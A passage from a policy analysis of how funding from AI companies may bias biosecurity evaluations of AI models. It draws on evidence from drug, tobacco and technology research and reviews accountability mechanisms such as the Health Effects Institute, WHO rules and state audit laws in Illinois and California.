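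Sponsors can benefit from the choice of comparison too. In a 2006 overview of clinical trials, most of the industry-funded trials compared the sponsor's drug with a placebo, another of the sponsor's drugs or a different dose of the same drug. Even if such a trial is conducted honestly, doctors can't learn from it whether a competitor's drug works better. In AI biosecurity, the equivalent choices include how difficult the task is, whether the model's filters are on, and which resources the comparison group may use.

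The choice of statistical standard can also affect findings. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give an example from Meta, the owner of Facebook. In a study of benefits to well-being, Meta's researchers accepted results with a P value below 0.1. A collaboration on the 2020 US election used a stricter test that corrected for having measured many outcomes. It found a 2.6% drop in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform. The P value was 0.015 before the correction and 0.076 after it, so the researchers did not count the drop as significant, although it would have met the standard used in the well-being study. Correcting for many outcomes is good practice, so the problem is that the two studies used different standards.

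Companies also decide which of their own findings to publish. Asbestos manufacturers were among the first to notice lung disease in their workers, and they kept quiet. More recently, four Meta employees told Congress that the company had hidden research on risks to children. Meta replied that any deletions would have been made to protect minors' privacy. AI developers also hold evidence that nobody else can see, and in biosecurity their silence is harder to interpret because some findings could be dangerous to publish.

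Researchers may censor themselves to keep future funding. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) describes how Imperial Tobacco withdrew its usual funding from a law conference at the University of Toronto after law students there helped bring charges against a chain of shops for selling tobacco to a minor. Other academics who hear of such a case can see the risk without being warned. Self-censorship is very hard to measure because it leaves no rejected paper or deleted passage. Surveys are a weak substitute because, as *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* points out, researchers may not notice outside influences on their own choices.

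Staff who move between funders, grantees and government bring expertise, but also friendships and hopes for future jobs. Abdalla and Abdalla mention a professor with indirect Google funding who criticised antitrust scrutiny of the company shortly before joining the Federal Trade Commission, which later dropped its case. This sequence doesn't prove that the appointment affected the decision. In AI biosecurity, staff have moved from OpenAI to its Foundation. This can help grantees because the donor understands their work, but an evaluator who criticises a company may be criticising a future employer as well as a funder.

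### Evidence from drug and device studies

The best evidence on sponsorship comes from medicine, where thousands of trials address similar questions and most list their funders. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, pooled the results of earlier comparisons. It included 75 papers, which together compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

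| Outcome | Sponsored studies compared with others (risk ratio) | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

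A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The figure for harms is too uncertain to support a conclusion. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on effectiveness as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality.

Good methods may not be enough to prevent funding bias, as the last row of the table shows. Sponsored studies were better blinded than the others, and Lundh and colleagues found no difference between the two groups of studies in how they assigned patients or followed them up. They concluded that the bias comes from something the standard quality checks don't cover. The choice of question or comparison is an obvious possible source, and the blinding in the Frontier Model Forum's novice trial couldn't correct for it.

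Some of the gap could have a cause other than bias. A company that spends millions on a trial will prefer drugs it expects to work, so its trials might succeed more often even if nobody distorted anything. Nobody assigned funders to these studies at random, so the comparison can't separate that explanation from bias. Choosing promising drugs doesn't justify claiming more than the data support, so the mismatch between results and conclusions is harder to excuse.

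More recent figures are consistent with this. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-sponsored trials. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials with only industry funding and in 80% of those that also had other funding. The paper reports this as an odds ratio of 2.9, which sounds much larger than the difference between the percentages. Heavily cited trials may also be unusually likely to have positive results, whoever funds them.

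Sponsors often do much of the work themselves. Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche (2012), in *Sponsors’ participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials*, examined 69 industry-sponsored trials published in *The Lancet*. Only one had academic authors who entered the data without the sponsor or a firm hired to run the trial. The AI companies had a much smaller part in the novice trial.

The effect also varies between fields. In nutrition, industry-funded studies reported only 3.2% more positive findings than others, according to *A Meta-Epidemiological Study of Positive Results in Clinical Nutrition Research*. Applying the drug-trial ratio to biosecurity would therefore be a guess.

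### Evidence on the choice of subjects

Lundh and colleagues compared the results of studies that someone had decided to pay for. Fabbri, Lai and colleagues (2018), in *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda*, looked at the earlier decision about what to study. They found 36 relevant articles from different fields:

- 19 compared the topics of research with different sponsors, and showed that industry tends to favour products and activities that it can sell.
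- 7 used internal company documents, which revealed strategies for steering whole fields towards topics that supported a company's legal or political position.
- 10 used surveys and interviews, in which researchers were generally aware that sponsors could influence their priorities.

This was a scoping review, which maps the available evidence without combining it into one estimate. It supports the claim that sponsors fund different topics from other funders. The claim that company money changes what a whole field studies is less certain, and *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* cites several researchers who found no significant skew in academic agendas.

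The tobacco industry deliberately steered the research it funded. In 1954 the largest American companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later the Council for Tobacco Research, to pay for independent science. Its associate scientific director came from a similar body that the sugar industry had created in 1943, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*. By 1986 the Council claimed to have spent more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers. Distinguished scientists sat on its advisory board, and Abdalla and Abdalla accept that much of the research was good. But most of the money went to subjects other than the health effects of smoking. Lawyers often decided what to fund, and they refused proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous. They also looked for other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. In a 1990 court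 case, the industry showed jurors a list of the universities and medical schools it had supported.

Tobacco money was also associated with different conclusions from the same body of evidence. *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* compares 106 reviews. Of the 39 that concluded passive smoking was harmless, 29 had authors with ties to the tobacco industry. After adjusting for the quality, topic and date of the reviews, the odds of this conclusion were 88 times as high for authors with industry ties as for those without. This estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval of 16 to 477, but even the lower end is a large difference.

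Governments also gave tobacco companies influence. When the US National Cancer Institute planned research into a less hazardous cigarette, it invited tobacco firms to join the planning committee because they knew the product better than its own staff. CAISI works with AI developers for a similar reason. Officials aren't wrong to ask companies for expertise they need, but the tobacco programme concentrated on developing a safer cigarette rather than on reducing sales.

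The public learned how the tobacco industry had operated only because court cases released millions of internal documents. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* reports that a 1998 legal settlement dissolved the Council and two other industry bodies, and that in 2006 a court barred American tobacco companies from recreating them. No comparable documents exist for AI companies' biosecurity funding, and nothing suggests that these companies have a similar plan.

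### Technology companies' money in universities

Abdalla and Abdalla examined the websites and CVs of 267 computer scientists at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley to see how many had ties to large technology companies, including OpenAI. They couldn't find enough information on many of these people, so the percentage with ties depends on how one treats the missing cases.

| Group and type of tie | Share of those with enough information | Share of everyone in the group |
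|---|---|---|
| All computer scientists, direct funding | 52% | 29% |
| All computer scientists, any financial tie | 84% | 47% |
| Those who had published on AI ethics, direct funding | 58% | 39% |
| Those who had published on AI ethics, any financial tie | 97% | 65% |

The right-hand column counts every unknown case as having no tie, so its figures are minimums. "Any financial tie" includes a student fellowship or an internship many years earlier. Abdalla and Abdalla warn that four elite universities can't represent all academics, that the comparison with tobacco is imperfect, and that they can't prove any intention to influence research. Their figures measure exposure to company money and don't show whether it affected anyone's work.

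Other academics who read the draft objected that peer review was enough to prevent bias. Abdalla and Abdalla answered that medicine also has peer review and doesn't regard it as a solution. The Cochrane figures support this answer. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) make a stronger criticism in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*. They argue that most earlier studies counted researchers' affiliations instead of checking who funded each paper, and did not compare company funding with public funding.

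Later writers have also made the 2020 findings sound broader than they were. Abdalla and Abdalla found that 10 of 17 opinion articles (59%) on the ethics of AI in *Nature* and *Science* had an author with an industry tie. Gnewuch and Ruas give what appears to be the same figure for papers in "top AI journals", without mentioning that there were only 17. A caption in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) applies the faculty results to academic computer scientists in general.

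Gnewuch and Ruas examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Companies funded 10% of those published from 2018 to 2022, while public and non-profit bodies funded 51%. The companies' share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. These figures are low partly because they include only funding that the papers acknowledge. Company-funded papers were disproportionately influential, with 12% highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none.

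*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared the subjects that companies and universities study, using an OpenAI model to help sort 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability. Company researchers increasingly concentrated on training and testing models before release. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-stakes problems after release, such as persuasion or medical use, so commercial motives can't be the whole explanation. Academics may avoid these subjects because companies hold the data.

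Social media research is the closest parallel to AI biosecurity, because researchers there also depend on companies for data and experiments. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 articles in leading journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had recently worked for, worked with or received money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, but a tie was apparent to readers in only 20%. The top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of the years of company support. About a third of the academic editors also had ties.

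Researchers with company ties also studied different subjects. They were overrepresented in work on why people share false news and scarce in work on how the platforms operate. This fits the idea that companies prefer research on users' behaviour to research on their products. Bak-Coleman and colleagues don't claim to have proved it, since the companies may have supported people who already had those interests. They also define a tie broadly enough to include an author who once wrote a paper with a Microsoft employee.

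### What carries over to biosecurity

The ways funding influences research in other fields carry over to AI biosecurity better than the figures from those fields do. Biosecurity evaluators depend on AI companies for models, just as social media researchers depend on platforms for data. The field is small, so funding a few teams can change most of its published work. Researchers can also choose among reasonable tests that give very different results. In the Los Alamos study and the novice trial, for example, one task was too easy and others were too hard.

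Only a handful of laboratory trials have so far tested whether AI helps people with biology, too few for a statistical comparison like Cochrane's. Suppose again that half of independent studies favour the sponsor's position and that sponsorship raises this to 64%. A researcher would need about 200 independent and 200 sponsored studies to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

It is also less clear than in drug research which results would favour the funder. A drug company wants its drug to work. An AI company may want evidence that its model gives novices little dangerous help, but it also wants customers to believe that the model is very good at biology. Some grantees also benefit from alarm about the risks, so bias in this field could go in either direction.

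The comparison with tobacco is weakest for defensive work. Wastewater sequencing produces no evidence that AI models are harmless, and it would be useful against a natural epidemic or an attack that involved no AI. A donor could still gain political credit from funding it, as Jeff Kaufman fears, but that interest would not distort the count of viruses in a sample. Tests of the donor's own models deserve much more suspicion.

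### What AI companies fund and what they leave out

AI companies and donors linked to them have commercial reasons to favor some research subjects over others. Better detection, new medicines and DNA screening reduce biological risks without slowing the sale of models, and some create new uses for AI. Companies have less reason to fund research on when to delay a release, on who should compensate victims of an AI-assisted attack, or on ordinary public health services.

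This expectation can be tested by comparing the known awards with those from Open Philanthropy, a large funder that was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Part of its grant list shows 24 biosecurity awards, worth about $32.1 million in total.

| Subject | AI companies and linked donors | Other funders |
|---|---|---|
| Outbreak detection | $17.2 million to SecureBio; shares in Valthos | $4 million in two Open Philanthropy grants to SecureBio; British government |
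| Medicines and vaccines | Shares in Red Queen Bio; free model use for CEPI | $3.7 million in three Open Philanthropy grants for antiviral drugs |
| Cleaner air and protective equipment | Planned by the OpenAI Foundation | $0.75 million for a study of far-UVC, a germ-killing light |
| DNA screening | Microsoft's project; free model use | No Open Philanthropy grant title mentions it |
| Tests of models and their users | Fees, the AI Safety Fund and the novice trial | CAISI, UK AISI, Sentinel Bio and Hewlett |
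| Removing dangerous knowledge from models | Developers' own work, using SecureBio's material | Part of the Hewlett grant |
| Delaying releases, and legal liability | No known award | No Open Philanthropy grant title mentions it |
| Ordinary public health services | No known award | No Open Philanthropy grant title mentions it; mainly governments |

The table partly confirms the expectation, since no known company award covers delays, liability or ordinary public health. But the grants in the Open Philanthropy list don't name these subjects either. A funder that wants to prevent rare catastrophes may neglect local clinics for reasons unrelated to selling AI. Government funding can have similar gaps. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) gives both an OpenAI grant programme and UK AISI's Alignment Project as examples of funding that mainly supported technical work. Research with human participants,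 including laboratory trials, costs more.

Companies also fund more than we would expect if they acted only out of narrow self-interest. For example, they pay to remove dangerous material from training data, and the OpenAI Foundation plans to fund masks and air cleaning.

The clearest difference between Open Philanthropy's grants and the known company awards is in policy work. More than half of the Open Philanthropy money in the list went to policy organisations, fellowships and meetings. The three largest policy recipients were the Council on Strategic Risks, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, which together received about $16.4 million. Such groups can lobby for rules that AI companies dislike. The main policy grant among the known company awards is a small one from OpenAI to NTI for work on sharing information across borders.

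This comparison may miss some relevant funding. Grant titles are a crude guide to spending, because an organisation can use general support for almost anything, including research on liability. Open Philanthropy also funded AI policy under a separate heading, and the OpenAI Foundation's unpublished resilience grants may cover subjects that seem neglected here.

Defenders of company funding can reply that specialists chose these priorities long before AI companies paid for them, and the list supports this. Open Philanthropy had already funded SecureBio's sequencing work, and the 2023 entries include another early-warning grant to SecureBio. So OpenAI's money didn't create the interest in detection or lead SecureBio to change course.

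That reply answers the charge that grantees let a donor choose their work, but it doesn't address Holman and Bruner's argument. A donor can change the field without changing what any organisation plans to do, by paying for more of the work it finds convenient. If detection grows several times faster than work on regulation, the field will eventually have more detection specialists to sit on committees and review proposals, and they will sincerely regard detection as important. They may well be right, but judging that requires knowing whether the neglected work would prevent more harm for the same money, and nobody has published a convincing answer for this field.

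### How concentrated the money is

No public figure covers all spending on AI biosecurity, so nobody can calculate one funder's share of the total. The available lists show that a few large awards can dominate the funding. In the Open Philanthropy list, four organisations received 76% of the money, and SecureBio alone received $8 million, or a quarter. The OpenAI Foundation's single grant to SecureBio's Detection division was more than twice that amount and larger than CAISI's entire funding for 2026.

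Donations from people who work at AI companies are even harder to count, because individual donors rarely publish what they give. Kaufman thinks his work would have suffered badly without these donations and other funds linked to AI companies.

Funding from independent charities also carries risks. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), AI safety philanthropy is concentrated in the United States, with a smaller centre in Britain. Voters can't remove these donors, who can withdraw faster than an election can change a government. Coefficient Giving supports SecureBio's AI division, several policy groups and the publication Transformer, so all of them could lose income if that one donor changed its priorities.

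Public funding offers the best chance of balancing private donors. Britain set aside £65 million for disease surveillance and countermeasures, separate from its AI Biosecurity Lab. That is several times larger than any of these grants and doesn't depend on free models. But governments don't always provide enough to balance private donors, as CAISI's small budget shows.

The Hewlett Foundation's $3.4 million grant to the University of Virginia, awarded on 12 September 2026, shows what independent funding can add. Stephen Turner and his colleagues will recruit about 150 students of biology and related subjects, and randomly assign them to write or correct laboratory instructions with either a frontier model or a web search. Staff at the company Signature Science will then score the instructions and try to carry them out, without knowing which group they came from. According to the university's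 School of Data Science, all the experiments will use harmless organisms and standard cell lines.

This design answers a different question from the novice trial. Students will write the plan and professionals will do the laboratory work, so the students' lack of laboratory skill won't obscure a good plan. However, the study will show less about whether a beginner could complete the work alone. Turner's colleagues will also test whether developers can remove risky knowledge from a model without making it less useful, which could support stricter limits on the knowledge models contain. No AI company is paying for this research, though companies may welcome or dislike the results.

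The grant is only a fifth the size of the OpenAI Foundation's award to SecureBio. More independent money would not automatically correct a bias, and Holman and Bruner found that it can make matters worse unless it comes with further restrictions. For example, a charity that looks for scientists with long publication records could pick the people whom company grants have already made productive. To avoid this, funders would need to look for good researchers whom the companies had passed over.

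### How a small group can set methods

The choice of methods can shape a field as much as the choice of grants, and few people are qualified to choose the methods. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* sets out plans for a group that will compare biological tests of AI models. NTI, a non-profit, runs the group with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and SecureBio provides technical advice. The participants come from organisations in China, the European Union, Britain and the United States that develop or conduct such tests.

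The group has good reason to exist, because two evaluators can report different results for the same model if one gave it more reasoning time, and readers may not know that the settings differed. The group plans to work out which conditions must match before two scores can be compared. It will also examine what each kind of test can establish, such as when a low score is enough to rule out a dangerous ability.

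The group's first planned products include a classification of tests, a report template, a list of research priorities, and an exercise in which participants interpret the same finding. The group will not test or certify models, approve a company's safety rules, or decide on releases. Its guidance will be voluntary, and members may discuss only public information.

Even so, its influence could be considerable. Evaluators who adopt the classification will tend to design tests that fit it. The list of priorities may also name organisations well placed to lead particular projects, which could guide funders towards groups that are already prominent. In a field this small, people from those groups may help write the list.

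Outsiders will struggle to check for such overlaps because participation is by invitation, NTI doesn't publish the membership, and the Chatham House Rule stops participants from revealing who said what. Confidentiality may be the only way to get Chinese and American evaluators to speak frankly about the flaws in their tests, but it also means readers of the guidance won't know how many participants work for AI companies or receive money from them. SecureBio takes fees from developers, and NTI has a grant from OpenAI. Neither tie is evidence that the guidance will favour anyone, and a group that excluded everyone with such ties would lose much of the field's expertise.

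The planned report template has fields for a test's purpose, model, procedure, results, assumptions and limitations, but not for who paid for it. NTI describes these plans as initial, so the group could still add a funding field before evaluators start using the template.

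## Rules that make the partnerships accountable

The available controls range from a funding statement in a report to a law requiring a developer to hand over its model. Each blocks only one of the ways a company can influence its partner, so most partnerships need several controls.

### Why disclosure leaves the incentives in place

Disclosure of funding is the easiest safeguard to adopt. If every report named its funder, readers could look for bias, compare paid evaluators with unpaid ones and notice when one company was paying for most of the work. SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5 had no funding statement.

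But disclosing a contract doesn't remove an evaluator's incentive to win another. Readers also have to decide how much to discount the findings, usually without a test of the same version by an unpaid evaluator for comparison.

Disclosure can make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of the coins in a jar, with suggestions from advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. These advisers exaggerated more when their incentive was disclosed, and the estimators didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. The experiment is a reason to add controls beyond disclosure, but it doesn't give the size of any effect in biosecurity, because estimating coins differs greatly from testing a model and professional evaluators have reputations to protect.

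### Controls on people, money and publication

Recusal means that a person with a stake in a decision takes no part in making it. It works when a colleague without that stake can take over, but fails when the whole organisation stands to benefit from the decision. In a small field, it can also exclude the only people who understand a test.

A firewall stops one division from benefiting directly from another's income. But, as at SecureBio, staff may still know who funds their colleagues, and the testers may still receive fees.

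Multi-year funding without conditions reduces the pressure of renewal. A recipient with a one-year grant is never more than twelve months from the next decision, while one with a five-year grant that the donor reviews in the fourth year has about three years with no decision pending. The pressure then returns, and the donor still chooses whom to support.

Publication rights limit a company's power over the finished work. A contract could give a developer 30 days to request the removal of trade secrets and hazardous details, and then let the evaluator publish without permission. OpenAI's sample terms require written approval, so the company can block publication by not replying. But a right to publish wouldn't stop evaluators from softening their own wording or require a developer to invite them back.

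Through competitive procurement, a government could hire the evaluator itself by publishing its criteria, inviting bids and assigning the winner to a developer. This would prevent the developer from picking a lenient tester. However, there are few qualified bidders, and many of them may have worked for the same developers. The winner would still need access to the model.

Public auditors, such as the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), can check how a government body spends its money and whether it follows its own rules. But they would rarely see a contract between a private evaluator and a private developer.

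### How the Health Effects Institute handles industry money

A pooled fund makes it harder for any one donor to punish a recipient, but the protection is weaker when the donors' own association runs the fund, as with the AI Safety Fund. The Health Effects Institute, a non-profit that studies air pollution, separates donors from decisions more thoroughly.

EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019) explains that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the motor vehicle industry founded the institute in 1980. Each side provides half of its core funds, according to Heierbacher (2010), in *Health Effects Institute (United States)*. The Health Effects Institute describes a structure that keeps both sponsors away from individual studies:

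1. The head of the EPA and the main industry sponsors agree on the board.
2. The board appoints two scientific committees without asking the sponsors to approve the members.
3. The Research Committee selects all studies through competition.
4. A separate Review Committee examines the results.
5. The institute publishes every result, whether positive or negative, with the Review Committee's commentary.

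The second committee is useful because scientists who chose and supervised a study have a reason to defend it. HEI Energy, an affiliate that studies oil and gas development, has copied this division of work.

The best-known test of this structure came in the late 1990s. The Harvard Six Cities Study and a larger study of American Cancer Society volunteers had linked fine particles in the air to earlier death, and the EPA relied on both studies when it set a stricter limit in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress wanted the raw data, but the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality. The institute gave the data to a separate team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.

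Krewski's team checked the data, repeated the original calculations and then tried other statistical methods. In its 2000 report, the team estimated that the risk of death was 28% higher in the most polluted of the six cities than in the least polluted, compared with 26% in the original study. For the larger study, the estimate was 18% instead of 17%. The team also found that the association was stronger among people with less education, and that sulphur dioxide was linked to deaths.

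Biosecurity researchers could use the same method when a study's details are too dangerous to publish. A second team could examine the full records of a disputed uplift trial and publish its own conclusion. The main difference from the Frontier Model Forum's novice trial would be that no funder sits on the body that decides whether to release the results.

### The institute's limits and critics

The reanalysis didn't end the political dispute. In 2013 a House committee subpoenaed the EPA for the data behind the two studies. In 2021 the EPA adopted a rule that would have given less weight to research whose data weren't public, but a court struck it down within weeks. Critics of the EPA argued that the public shouldn't have to accept costly regulation based on data that only selected scientists could see. Defenders replied that releasing health records would have broken a promise to the participants.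 Supporters of secret biological tests would face the same criticism, and having a trusted second team check the results would answer only part of it.

The institute was also slow to produce results. Six years after its creation, it had completed only four projects and had 49 under way at an estimated cost of $15 million, according to GAO's *Air Quality Standards*. That pace was tolerable because air pollution changes slowly, but an AI model may be out of date before a two-year study ends. A similar body for AI would need to run quick tests alongside its long trials.

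Both sponsors retain some power over the institute because they have a say over the board and either could stop paying. The EPA awarded the institute $25 million for 2015–2020, a large sum for an air-pollution charity to replace. The Health Effects Institute (2025) says its model has yielded credible research, but that is its own assessment.

The institute's approach would be harder to apply to AI for two further reasons. First, the institute's sponsors often want different answers, since one regulates the other. A fund paid for by several AI companies and a government eager for them to succeed might lack that balance. Second, scientists can buy a car and test its exhaust without the manufacturer's permission, but they can't test an unreleased AI model unless its developer gives them access. A similar institute for AI would therefore solve much of the funding problem without giving scientists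 access to unreleased models.

### The World Health Organization's stricter line

The World Health Organization (WHO) accepts no private-sector contributions, in cash or in kind, for its normative work, which includes setting standards and guidelines. This rule is in its Framework of Engagement with Non-State Actors, which member states adopted in 2016. The Health Effects Institute, by contrast, accepts industry money for research that informs the regulation of that industry.

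WHO may take company support for other work, but no programme may depend on private money to continue. If the company could have a commercial interest in an activity, the benefit to public health must clearly outweigh the risks. WHO also assesses partners beforehand, keeps a public register of them, and refuses all engagement with the tobacco and arms industries.

The ban on support for normative work would let scientists at the UK AI Biosecurity Lab use donated credits to look for vaccines, but not to advise the medicines regulator on rules for AI-designed drugs. The rule against dependence would require the lab to have a plan for continuing without the credits. Both conditions would be more useful than a general promise of independence, because outsiders could check whether the lab had met them.

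WHO has separate rules for philanthropic foundations, but they cover only foundations whose governance is independent of companies. The OpenAI Foundation controls a company and shares most of its board with it, so WHO might well treat the foundation as part of the private sector.

The framework has weaknesses too. WHO's own staff judge most of the risks, and they may be too lenient when the organisation is short of money. It can also be unclear what counts as normative work. A team that uses donated credits to develop a test of biological risk may consider its work research, even if regulators later adopt the test as a standard.

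### What Illinois will require from 2028

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has the strongest audit requirement among American state laws on frontier AI. The act covers the risk that a model will give expert-level help in creating or releasing a biological weapon, if this could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The audit requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Many specialised biology models use far less computing, so the law may not cover some tools that matter to biosecurity.

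From 1 January 2028, each of these developers must hire an outside auditor every year. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but can't make the fee depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The law doesn't define "financial interest", so it's unclear whether grants count. If a developer's associated foundation funded another division of the auditor, the developer could argue that the auditor had no financial interest in the developer itself.

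The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law, including its duty to comply with its own published safety framework. A developer could therefore pass the audit by faithfully following a weak framework. Checking compliance is also different from testing what a model can do. The auditor must receive all the materials reasonably needed to check compliance, but the law doesn't guarantee access to a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, or weeks of testing by biologists.

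Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The report must list the auditors, explain their methods and disclose any conflicts of interest. The developer makes the redactions, to protect interests such as trade secrets, public safety and national security, and must describe and justify the redactions as far as those interests allow. The state's emergency agency and attorney general may request access to the report, but the developer may redact that version too. Any unredacted copy that the state obtains is exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

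The main gap in the Illinois law is that a developer could redact an embarrassing finding by calling it a public safety risk, and state officials might have no right to see the original. The auditor would know, but the developer can bind the auditor to confidentiality. The law could have closed this gap by giving the state the final decision on redactions.

Penalties are modest for companies of this size. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). For a company that just meets the revenue threshold, the largest first fine would be 0.2% of annual revenue. Developers may worry more about bad publicity from a critical audit.

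The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the Illinois law as a move from asking companies to describe their safety procedures to making them show that the procedures work. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the delay until 2028 gives auditors time to build the necessary expertise. The delay also means that for more than a year, Illinois law will not require these developers to hire an auditor.

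### California, New York and the European Union

California has passed two laws about auditors, but neither requires frontier developers to hire one. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the final text, the state must publish criteria for "independent verification organizations" by 1 January 2028. AI companies can choose whether to use one. Those that do must pay reasonable market rates, and the payment can't depend on the findings. Companies have some reason to volunteer, because a court could treat an audit that meets the state's standards as relevant evidence if someone sued over harm from a model.

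SB 813 doesn't mention biological risk. Designated organisations must report each year on their methods and any relevant changes in their funding, but the law doesn't require them to publish their assessments of individual models. The state must also consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies, which brings in expertise and lets the industry help shape the criteria.

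The second law, AB 1405, sets rules for auditors who check compliance with California law. From 2029 they will have to register with the state. The law forbids auditors to evaluate their own work (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026), which addresses the problem of evaluators who have helped design a model's safeguards. Anyone who has worked on a subject for a company must wait 12 months before auditing that subject there. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it.

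An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law has no such waiting period, so an auditor could finish a favourable report and join the company the next month. The report must describe any serious gaps in the auditor's access, but it goes to the company, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. The law may not cover ordinary tests of a model's biological abilities at all, because it applies only to audits of controls that a company needs to comply with state law.

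New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its definition of catastrophic risk, which includes biological weapons, is almost the same as Illinois's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Developers must publish their safety frameworks and a report when they release a model, but the act doesn't require an independent audit. Supporters had sought audit requirements in both the RAISE Act and California's main frontier AI law, but legislators left those requirements out.

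Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories must always assess certain risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. They also agree to let qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for a suitable evaluator and found none. The second exception could matter in biology, where specialists are scarce.

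| Rule | Biological risk | Outside check | Who chooses and pays | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Named | Expected of signatories, with exceptions | Developer chooses and would normally pay | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce the risk |
| Illinois SB 315 | Named | Yearly audit from 2028 | Developer | Summary and redacted report |
| California SB 813 | Not named | Voluntary | Assessed company | State criteria; no duty to publish each assessment |
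| California AB 1405 | Not named | None required; sets rules for auditors | Left to the company | Register of auditors; no duty to publish reports |
| New York RAISE Act | Named | None required | Does not arise | Developer's own framework and release reports |

All five rules leave the choice of evaluator to the developer. Taking that choice away would be the most direct way to stop companies from shopping for a lenient tester. A public body could keep a list of qualified biological evaluators, assign one to each model and charge the developer a fixed fee. The law would also have to specify which versions of the model the evaluator receives and for how long.

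More rules may follow. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy organisation, told MLex (2026) that she expected 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit". California has prepared by setting standards for auditors before it makes audits compulsory.

### What the companies have promised voluntarily

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, calls for four layers of control. Developers are to monitor their models for dangers including biosecurity threats, have an internal team check those controls, hire an external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the work. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the signatories as executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive attended but didn't sign.

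President Trump called the one-page accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves". According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord has no common auditor appointed by the government and no single testing method. Each company could therefore hire a different auditor to answer a different question, and the auditors' reports might not be comparable.

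The companies' first test will be meeting the accord's deadlines at the end of 2026 and in January 2027. Their progress so far is unknown. A company could show progress by naming its auditor, stating whether the auditor has biological expertise, and publishing the terms on which the auditor can report.

The accord might still lead to stronger rules, since it leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law. But an earlier federal order, which Trump signed in June 2026, also set up a voluntary process, in this case a review of frontier models before release (PPC Land, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order (Fortune, 2026). Their support may be sincere, but companies give up little by endorsing a review they can decline.

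In September 2026 Anthropic also pledged to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company instead of receiving a model shortly before its release. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Embedding could give evaluators more time and let them see earlier versions of a model, internal tests and discussions about safeguards. But people who work beside a company's staff for months may start to share their assumptions, and the company can end the arrangement because it is voluntary. It is not known whether either company has admitted specialists in biology, or who would pay them and control their reports.

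### Credits given to public bodies

Freedom-of-information, gift and procurement laws were mostly written for documents, objects and purchases, and donated model use fits awkwardly into all three.

In the United States, anyone can request an agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act, including an agreement to use a model. The agency can withhold classified material and a company's confidential commercial information. If the agreement is a CRADA, the type of research contract that CAISI has with Scale AI, the government can also withhold some commercially valuable results for up to five years, long enough for several generations of models to be released.

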